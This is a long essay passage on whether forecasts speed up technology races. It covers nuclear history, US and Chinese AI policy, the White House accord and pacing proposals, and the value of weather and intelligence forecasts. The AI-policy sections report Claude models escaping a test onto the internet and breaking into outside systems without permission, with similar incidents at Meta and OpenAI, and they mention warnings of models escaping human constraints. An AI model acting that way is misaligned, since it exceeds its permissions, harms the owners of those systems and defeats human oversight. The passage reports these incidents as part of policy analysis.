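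Whether governments acted on advice depended on politics. Lee DuBridge signed the advice against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and five years later he chaired the committee that proposed Killian's panel. Truman rejected the hydrogen bomb advice about four months after learning of a Soviet bomb, when the military and much of Congress opposed it. Eisenhower had asked for the Killian panel's advice himself, and it gave both the air force and the CIA something they could use. Groves could dismiss British intelligence in 1944 because nobody would have blamed him for finishing the bomb too soon. Nixon's decision was also easier because few people in his government wanted the weapon.

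More accurate forecasts would still have changed some of these decisions. An early, reliable count of Soviet bombers would have removed the main argument for the extra B-52s. A better estimate in 1940 of how much uranium a bomb needed might have delayed the project, while with a correct prediction of the Soviet test, work on the hydrogen bomb might have started sooner. Tomasik's worry applies more to forecasts of what technology can do than to counts of what a rival already has.

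These cases are too few, and too closely connected, to show how often good forecasting speeds up races. Fear of Germany helped to produce the American bomb, which led to the Soviet one, which led to the hydrogen bomb and then to the fear of surprise attack behind Killian's panel. The cases are also famous because something dramatic happened. If an analyst once persuaded a minister that a rival was not building a weapon, and the minister cancelled a programme before it began, historians may never have noticed. The United States has also released far more of its files than Russia has, so historians know much more about what Americans feared than about why Soviet leaders built 1,500 missile launchers.

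## Government foresight and the race to build advanced AI

The American and Chinese governments both came to expect powerful AI, and both have raced to build it while also regulating it. The US government has used its money and legal powers mostly to get AI sooner and to keep advanced chips from China, while federal safety measures have been voluntary. China has binding domestic AI rules but has also spent heavily to catch up. It is hard to show that forecasts caused any of this, because officials were also reacting to accidents, companies and each other.

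### A race in official language

The United States was trying to slow China's progress in AI before ChatGPT was released. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A month later the government banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China.

Biden also looked for limits, and on 16 November 2024 he and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S.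 Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

Critics replied that the commission had little evidence that China had a crash programme to race against, which makes the proposal look rather like the alarm over Japan's fifth-generation computers. Congress has not set up the proposed programme. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It aims to use AI in scientific research, and an executive order cannot provide new funding.

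Racing did become policy in a looser sense. Trump's officials wrote in their AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The plan had 103 recommendations, and agencies have responded with grants, new standards, model evaluations and purchasing arrangements, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Helberg became an under secretary of state. In February 2026 he attended an AI summit in India where the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

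### Testing bodies with new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Both have since changed their names and remits. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It dropped work on bias and free speech to concentrate on crime and national security, but kept testing models for dangerous abilities. A month earlier, the British government had accepted a plan to increase its public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030.

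The American institute changed more. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center still tests American models under voluntary agreements, but it also assesses foreign ones. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones.

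Officials who began by looking for dangers now also compare the United States with its main rival. The race models suggest that publishing these comparisons is riskier than publishing findings about danger.

### Warnings that also advertise progress

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that programmers had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

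Every rival also learned that such an AI model was possible. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a laboratory can either warn the public or tell defenders in confidence. Anthropic did some of both, giving defenders the AI model and announcing the achievement publicly.

The responses were mostly defensive. The American Treasury secretary and the head of the central bank called in the leaders of large banks to discuss the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model of its own to vetted defenders. OpenAI had started its programme for these defenders in February, so it may have already planned the release, though the timing suggests a response to a competitor.

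The US government then moved to inspect new models and to use them. In May the military announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models, which the government kept confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), pointed out that the process gave the government priority access to these systems. With early access, a government can check a model for dangers, but it can also find uses for the model before anyone else.

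OpenAI gave a clearer example of news about progress leading to more work when it reported that rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere had prompted its own work on the Navier-Stokes problem. This Millennium Problem is to determine whether the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. A rumour of success is useful even to someone who knows nothing about the method, because it suggests that existing tools are good enough. Georgy Flyorov drew a similar conclusion in 1942 from the missing articles on nuclear physics.

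OpenAI's account supports Tomasik's worry more directly than most evidence does, because the company itself named the cause. But it explains only why OpenAI took up the problem when it did, and the company might have done so a few months later anyway. It also doesn't show whether rumours make laboratories reckless, since work on a mathematical proof doesn't involve safety tests that a laboratory could skip.

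Companies have commercial reasons to publicise alarming results. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. In its leaked prospectus, it had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a value of more than $2 trillion (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Investors may take the warning as evidence of a powerful product. The warning can still be true, but outsiders have reason to want independent tests.

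The June order came two months after the Mythos announcement, but the timing doesn't show what caused the government's actions. Officials may have been responding to the announcement or to requests from the companies, or carrying out plans they had already made. They do seem to have acted after demonstrations more than after predictions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains about this slowness and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. AI, by contrast, had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

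### Six companies promise to police themselves

In 2026, AI models began breaking into other people's computers without being told to. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and entered outside systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September, the heads of Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only AI that exceeds people.

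Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu notes that on the same day Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and promised not to "stifle" the technology.

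In December the companies agreed on the dates listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone has checked a model.

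The task force that negotiated these dates may matter more to forecasting than the accord does. Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027, and it also aims to prevent overregulation (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). It may let the industry set up its own standards body (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The director of national intelligence oversees the agencies that hardly used their own prediction market. But the president asked for this report, and the panel Eisenhower asked for had far more influence than unrequested forecasts have had.

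American states have made binding rules. A 2025 California law, for instance, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### China builds, restricts and warns

China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. To that end, it started a third state chip fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and an AI fund in 2025, with about 60 billion yuan. China had already been trying for years to make its own chips when the American chip controls gave it a stronger reason to do so. In August 2025 the government also set a target of more than 90 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2030. This fits Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries gain more from spreading a technology than from inventing it.

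Chinese AI regulation is stricter than American federal regulation in some ways. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, although officials have used the rules mainly to control political content. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

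On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and large computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft covers companies that run a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt. The commerce ministry said the controls were meant partly to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. The controls could keep Chinese advances from rivals for longer, but nothing in them would slow research inside China.

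The warnings have become more serious too. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI that rapidly improves itself could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

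Foreign governments should treat the essay as weak evidence of restraint, because a government that intended to race could also publish it while giving up almost nothing. By Andrew Kydd's test, China would give better evidence if it delayed a large training run in a way that outsiders could check. The same test applies to American promises.

| Measure | Main purpose | Money or legal force |
|---|---|---|
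| American chip controls, since 2022 | Slow China's AI | Law, partly relaxed in 2025 |
| Manhattan Project proposal, 2024 | Build AGI first | None |
| American military agreements, May 2026 | Put AI to military use | Agreements with companies |
| American model reviews, from June 2026 | Check new models | Voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Make AI development safer | Voluntary |
| Chinese chip and AI funds, 2024–25 | Catch up and rely less on imports | State money |
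| Chinese chatbot rules, since 2023 | Control content and security | Law |
| Chinese export list, October 2026 | Limit who gets Chinese technology | Draft, with advance registration |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Warn about loss of control | None |

The chip controls don't fit a simple story of two countries racing. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The American government probably wouldn't have made that deal if it had been sure that the winner of the race would dominate the world.

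### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. They worried that AI could soon build better AI faster than people could check it. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

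In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed a law for the companies that build the most capable models. They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The government could block a training run or a release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

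To estimate roughly how much this could slow progress, suppose each model takes six months to build and the company immediately starts using it to help build the next. Waiting 60 to 90 days before using each model would lengthen the cycle by at most a third to a half, so five generations would take 40 to 45 months instead of 30. The true delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

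Anthropic has adopted a weaker, 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may make little difference to the world as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

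That estimate helps answer an objection from David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, as Anthropic has shown, but a company that slows down alone gives up part of its lead and barely changes when the technology arrives. A law would apply to its competitors as well. The embedded evaluators could also help with the problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because each company would learn sooner whether the others had stopped.

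When Amodei published the November proposals, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models cannot. For example, a $10 million audit is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up with sales of $5 million. This would be a strong argument against applying the rules to every model, but it is weaker against rules for the few companies that can afford to train the most capable ones. VandeHei and Allen add that small models carry risks too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards, so exempting them is also risky.

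Amodei's interests are harder to set aside. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A leading company may gain from rules that slow everyone down. This gives legislators a reason to write the rules themselves, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

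Amodei admits another difficulty with Anthropic's attempt to raise standards by example. A leading company has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set a good example, it leads others to race too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low to make this worthwhile.

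Amodei also rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The alternative is to go somewhat slower while tighter chip controls hold China back, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to do this. But the controls also give China a reason to speed up its own chip industry, which would eventually leave less time for caution. Amodei hopes to talk to China about safety at the same time.

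Others doubt that countries have to race as much as they believe. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, including human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an explicit agreement. Grace also points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because people know it would do them no good. If very powerful AI would probably destroy whoever built it, accurate forecasts could be enough to stop governments from building it. The argument fails if governments think the risk is real but worth taking. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states may still race when they face a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

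### AI advisers for officials

Some people want to speed up one kind of AI so that governments can cope with the rest. Forethought, a research organisation studying the arrival of advanced AI, made the case in *AI Tools for Existential Security*. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that could do a lot of good, draws heavily on Forethought's piece in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*.

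Both organisations expect AI to make decisions harder, because a century of technical progress could arrive in a decade and leave officials months to make choices that used to take years. AI could also help them make those choices. Some tools would inform officials by checking facts or forecasting a policy's effects, and others would help rivals cooperate. An AI could search through thousands of possible treaties for one that both sides prefer to no treaty, or inspect a laboratory and report whether it had broken an agreement without revealing its other secrets.

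Such tools may arrive late unless someone makes a special effort. 80,000 Hours notes that scientists had the basic technology for mRNA vaccines in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines did not arrive until 2020. If a verification tool came even a few months earlier, governments might agree on limits before a dangerous system existed. Speeding up such tools applies Bostrom's differential development to AI itself.

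Tomasik's two worries apply to these tools in a new form. One is that work on them would bring dangerous AI sooner, by attracting money and excitement or by improving abilities that are themselves risky. 80,000 Hours concedes that forecasting is a hard case, because an AI that predicts the world well may also plan well, which could make it harder to control. It replies that the extra excitement adds very little when billions are already going into AI, that developers can choose safer tools such as fact-checkers, and that some speed-up might be worth accepting in return for wiser decisions.

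The scale of existing investment also weakens the case for helping. If companies already spend so much that a few more projects would hardly hasten AI, they may build the decision tools too. 80,000 Hours answers that companies will build what they can sell. A bank will pay for forecasts of share prices, but few customers will pay for forecasts of how a rival government would respond to a treaty. This is reasonable, though companies already sell forecasts on many public questions for a few dollars. Tools for negotiation and verification have fewer obvious buyers, so outside help would probably make more difference there.

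The other worry is that a group could use better forecasts or negotiating tools to gain an unfair advantage, or even to seize power. 80,000 Hours thinks few people are truly malicious and that most harmful decisions come from mistakes, which better tools would reduce. It also recommends giving many people access to the tools. American policy partly departs from that recommendation, since the military is putting advanced AI on classified networks and the government has priority access to new models. A rival that can't see how well those systems work may assume they are highly capable.

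Even governments that want to avoid disaster may cut corners when they know a race is close. Giving everyone access to forecasting tools would not remove that danger. Tools that let each side check whether the other has stopped racing would do more to reduce it than tools that show who is ahead.

80,000 Hours is fairly cautious. It would like a few hundred thoughtful people to work on these tools for now, and it warns that some projects could do harm. Forethought would like many more people to work on them.

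### One assessment for both sides

Rivals can also study the danger together. After the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain held in November 2023, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led independent experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report*. They review the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong, and leave policy to governments. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025.

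An assessment like this avoids some of the problems with national forecasts because it gives both sides the same evidence about danger and does not rank countries. If Chinese and American officials disagree about whether AI could escape control, they can at least argue about the same experiments. A finding is also harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda if a country's own experts helped review it.

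The main weakness of the International AI Safety Report is that it relies on published research. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. An international panel can't assess those models if it never sees them. In October 2025, Bengio's group started publishing shorter updates between editions, which help it keep up with rapid progress but don't give it access to secret models.

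A government can also refuse to take part. The United States declined to endorse the second edition in February 2026, while China, Britain and the European Union supported it. At the summit in India that month, American officials rejected global AI governance, so the refusal probably reflected their general policy more than an objection to any particular finding. There is little evidence so far that either edition has changed what a major power builds.

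The two governments have had more success with a narrower form of sharing. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, they took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. One government could use it to explain that a runaway AI agent had caused a break-in before the other mistook it for an attack. Even with the hotline, neither government would have a way to check what the other was training. Since the visit, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

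## What better-informed decisions are worth

The best-measured benefits of better forecasts come from weather forecasting. Faster progress in American hurricane forecasting has saved about $2 billion per hurricane, and halving the errors in daily temperature forecasts would save about 2,200 American lives a year. Preventing a war or containing a pandemic would be worth far more, but the benefit of forecasting one depends on how likely a government is to act on the forecast, which nobody has measured.

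### The value of information

A forecast is worth as much as it improves the expected outcome of someone's decision. Suppose a town has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flood each spring. Moving people and equipment out in time would cost $10 million and, if a flood came, prevent $60 million of damage. Without a forecast, the mayor doesn't move them, because moving would prevent only $6 million of damage on average (0.1 × $60 million), which is less than it would cost.

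Suppose a forecaster issues a warning in one spring out of five. A flood comes in 40 per cent of the springs with a warning and 2.5 per cent of the springs without one. After a warning, staying put would cost $24 million on average, so the mayor spends $10 million on moving. In other years the mayor stays and loses $1.5 million on average. The average cost is now 0.2 × $10 million + 0.8 × $1.5 million = $3.2 million, so the forecast is worth $2.8 million a year. A perfect forecast would be worth $5 million a year, because the mayor would spend $10 million in only one year out of ten.

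The warnings are worth nothing if the mayor ignores them. They would also be worth nothing if a warning meant only a 15 per cent chance of a flood, because moving is worthwhile only when the chance is above 10/60, or about 17 per cent. By this measure, the American intelligence agencies' prediction market was worth very little, however accurate it was, because so few reports used it.

### Hurricanes

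In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States from 2005 to 2022, comparing the wind speed forecast for each county with the actual wind speed. Counties where hurricane-force winds were forecast received $36 million more in federal money for protection, such as evacuations and temporary levees, which suggests that officials used the forecasts. When a forecast was too low by 10 metres per second, damage in the county was $220 million higher than it would have been with a perfect forecast.

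Molina and Rudik value an improvement using σ, the standard deviation of the forecast errors, and β, the extra damage for each unit of squared error. Reducing σ by a small amount saves 2σβ times that amount. In counties that experience hurricane-force winds, β is about $5.5 million. With σ at its average of 1.4 metres per second, each metre per second of improvement saves about $15.5 million per county, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly $6 million to $25 million. The method includes the cost of precautions, including unrecorded ones.

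Hurricane forecast errors shrank by 0.4 per cent a year before 2007, when Congress ordered a programme to improve the forecasts, and by 3 per cent a year afterwards. Molina and Rudik estimate that this faster improvement cut the total cost of later hurricanes by 19 per cent, or an average of $2 billion per hurricane. The programme spent about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, an eighth of the estimated savings from one average hurricane. But Molina and Rudik assume that errors would otherwise have kept shrinking at the old rate, and better satellites and computers might have sped up the improvement without the programme.

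The estimate has also changed a good deal. Molina and Rudik (2023) put the saving at $5 billion per hurricane in an earlier draft, while another of their drafts found that improvements since 2009 had cut costs by only 5 per cent, or hundreds of millions of dollars per hurricane. The agency responsible for the forecasts paid for the research. Still, even the lowest of these figures would have repaid the programme within a few storms.

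### Hot days

*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) matched deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the previous day's temperature forecasts, and compared days with the same temperature but different forecasts. On hot days, a forecast that was 1°C too cool led to 0.07 extra deaths per 100,000 people over six days, about 3 per cent of a normal day's deaths. A forecast that was too hot had almost no effect.

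This asymmetry is why accuracy saves lives. If forecasts that were too hot saved as many people as forecasts that were too cool killed, the effects would cancel out and smaller errors would save nobody. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1,000 to 3,500.

At the $9.5 million per life they use, those lives are worth $21 billion. But people give something up to stay safe. On hot days, people spent 40 fewer minutes on leisure for each extra degree in the forecast, even when the actual temperature was the same. After subtracting the costs of acting on forecasts, Shrader and colleagues value the improvement at $2.1 billion a year, a tenth of what it would be if they counted only the lives saved.

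Later work by some of the same researchers looked ahead to 2100. Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, estimate that the improvement forecasters expect would cut American deaths from heat by 18 per cent, and that faster improvement would cut them by 25 per cent. These projections rest on the expectations of only 11 forecasters, because the other 37 in the survey gave no usable numbers. If the climate stayed as it is now, the faster improvement would save about 2,900 lives a year, close to the most that even perfect next-day forecasts could save.

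The main projections assume people will keep responding to forecasts as they do now. In Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Thies warns that this may not hold. If a forecast is almost always right, people may rely on it so heavily that a rare mistake does more harm than it would today. A government that trusted its forecasters completely would face the same danger.

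### Farmers and the monsoon

The strongest evidence that forecasts change what people do comes from a randomised trial in India, where farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. A late monsoon means a shorter growing season. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) studied 250 villages in the state of Telangana. They gave farmers in 100 villages a monsoon forecast about 40 days ahead and offered farmers in another 50 insurance. Farmers in the remaining 100 villages got neither and served as the comparison group.

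The forecast predicted an average monsoon, which was better than some farmers had expected and worse than others had. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, farmers who had expected a late monsoon planted 21 per cent more land. Those who had expected an early one planted 22 per cent less, and some seem to have put more effort into other businesses. Telling everyone to plant more would have helped the first group and harmed the second.

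Families who received the forecast ate 7 per cent more food per person by value. A difference at least this large had about a 4 per cent chance of arising by luck, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The effects on profits were unclear, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July.

The trial also covered only one season, in which the forecast was correct. Tests on past data suggest it is correct about 73 per cent of the time. If a wrong forecast did as much harm as a correct one does good, the average benefit would be 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 times the benefit of a correct one. Farmers seem to take accuracy into account. *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2019) found that investment and migration responded to India's official monsoon forecast in the areas where it was accurate.

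Forecasts are cheap to share, so even a modest benefit could justify the cost. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring AI weather forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents per farmer.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Congress authorised war days later. After the invasion in March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war cost the United States roughly $2 trillion and killed about 4,500 of its troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

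The agencies made mistakes that better methods might have caught. Much of what they believed about mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not been able to question. Most agencies also thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's experts said, correctly, that the tubes were better suited to rockets.

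However, better analysis would probably not have reached the right answer. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis concludes that it would only have made the agencies less certain, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the past and had obstructed inspectors for years. Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner argue in *Superforecasting* (2015) that a less certain estimate might have changed the vote in Congress.

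That would have required at least 28 senators or 82 representatives to switch sides, since the votes were 77 to 23 in the Senate and 296 to 133 in the House. The full estimate already included dissents from the State Department's analysts, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary.

President George W. Bush was even less likely to change course. Congress, not the White House, had requested the estimate. Paul Pillar, who oversaw intelligence analysis on the Middle East, later wrote that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. The invasion began in March 2003, two weeks after the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported that inspectors in Iraq had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

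In January 2003 the agencies also correctly warned that Iraq after Saddam Hussein would be deeply divided and that its factions might fight one another. The administration still sent too few troops to keep order and then disbanded the Iraqi army. It could have acted on this forecast without giving up the war, so the forecast may have had a better chance of saving lives than a more accurate weapons estimate.

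If better analysis had a 1 per cent chance of preventing the war, it was worth about $20 billion to the United States alone, as much as the savings from ten hurricanes. At 5 per cent, it was worth $100 billion. These percentages are guesses, and nothing in the record can show which is closer to the truth.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

Warnings of COVID-19 came early. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak started. On 28 January 2020, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, the American national security adviser told President Trump that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. Trump did not declare a national emergency until 13 March.

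Delay is harmful because infections multiply. If they double every three days, waiting a week makes an outbreak about five times as large. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in May 2020 that adopting the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of the first 65,000 American deaths from Covid-19. Britain's official inquiry reported in 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England, nearly half of those in the first wave. Both estimated effects are smaller than simple doubling suggests, partly because many people had begun staying at home before governments told them to.

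At $9.5 million per life, 36,000 lives are worth about $340 billion, as much as the savings from 170 hurricanes. This figure is probably too high, because most of the victims were old and the usual value of a life is based on people of all ages. The models also assume that people would have obeyed the rules just as well if fewer of their neighbours had died. Some of those saved might have died in a later wave, although by then many could have had better treatment or a vaccine.

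More accurate forecasts might not have been necessary. On 20 February, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave only a 3 per cent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, which it did. But even a 3 per cent chance was enough to justify cheap precautions. If $1 billion of masks and tests would prevent $100 billion of harm in a pandemic, a government should buy them whenever the chance of a pandemic is above 1 per cent. Governments that waited until they were sure missed the weeks when precautions would have helped most.

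Taiwan recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. At the same death rate, the United States would have had about 100, instead of more than 350,000. As an island, Taiwan could control its borders more easily. It had also set up a national command centre for epidemics after SARS, a related disease, killed dozens of people there in 2003. Its advantage came more from having an institution ready to act than from a better forecast.

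### Putting a number on an institution

Some people have tried to estimate the value of improving a whole institution. The Effective Institutions Project, which looks for ways to improve the decisions of powerful organisations, has published two methods. One values a specific reform by multiplying its benefit by the increase in its chance of success, subtracting the expected harm and comparing the result with the cost. The other gives a rough upper limit on what any reform of an institution could achieve:

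potential gain = harm at stake × share that reform could prevent × share that nobody else would prevent anyway.

The project applied the first method to a campaign in Zürich. In 2019 the city adopted a law that roughly doubled its foreign aid budget, to about $8 million a year, and directed officials to consider evidence of cost-effectiveness. The project measured the benefit in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is usually a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year.

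| Use of $100,000 | Estimated WELLBYs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Zürich campaign | 40 to 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Cash for poor households | 180 to 900 | 400 |
| Malaria prevention | 1,500 to 8,500 | 4,000 |

The campaign is known to have cost about $220,000, and trials support the estimates for cash and malaria prevention. But the project had to guess how closely the city's grants would match the best charities and whether the law would last 25 years or 80. The campaigners had also guessed beforehand that they had a 9 per cent chance of winning. The Zürich case provides little evidence about forecasting, since much of the benefit came from giving more money to poor people.

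The second case, on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is closer to the subject but much more speculative. The FDA had declined to authorise AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine without an American trial while a large stockpile sat unused. The project considered a better emergency plan for the agency, and then how much such reforms could reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

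Published estimates of the existential risk from pandemics over the next century run from 0.0002 to 3 per cent. The project guessed that the FDA could influence between 0.1 and 5 per cent of that risk, and smaller shares of other risks. Together, these guesses put the existential risk that the FDA could influence at 0.00001 to 0.171 percentage points. The project then guessed that reforms could remove 60 per cent of this risk, and that half of that reduction would happen anyway. The upper limit on the additional reduction is therefore 0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.05 percentage points.

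The top of the range is about 17,000 times the bottom, so the calculation is not very informative. The project considered a reduction of 0.0001 to 0.001 percentage points more likely. But it had also called a 1-in-10,000 chance that the FDA would decide humanity's future "more plausible" than the maximum. Multiplying that chance by 0.6 and 0.5 gives a reduction of 0.003 percentage points, three times the top of the range it considered more likely.

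Even the preferred range implies a large benefit. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, reducing its probability by 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 lives on average. The estimate leaves out any harm the reforms might do, such as speeding up dangerous technology by making government more capable.

### Why the weather is easier to measure

Shrader and colleagues had 13.6 million observations in their first study, each covering one county on one day. Molina and Rudik had about 95,000, each covering one county in one hurricane. With that many cases, researchers can compare similar days or storms that had different forecasts. They can't do this for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because it happened once and nobody can observe what would have happened if Congress had read a better estimate.

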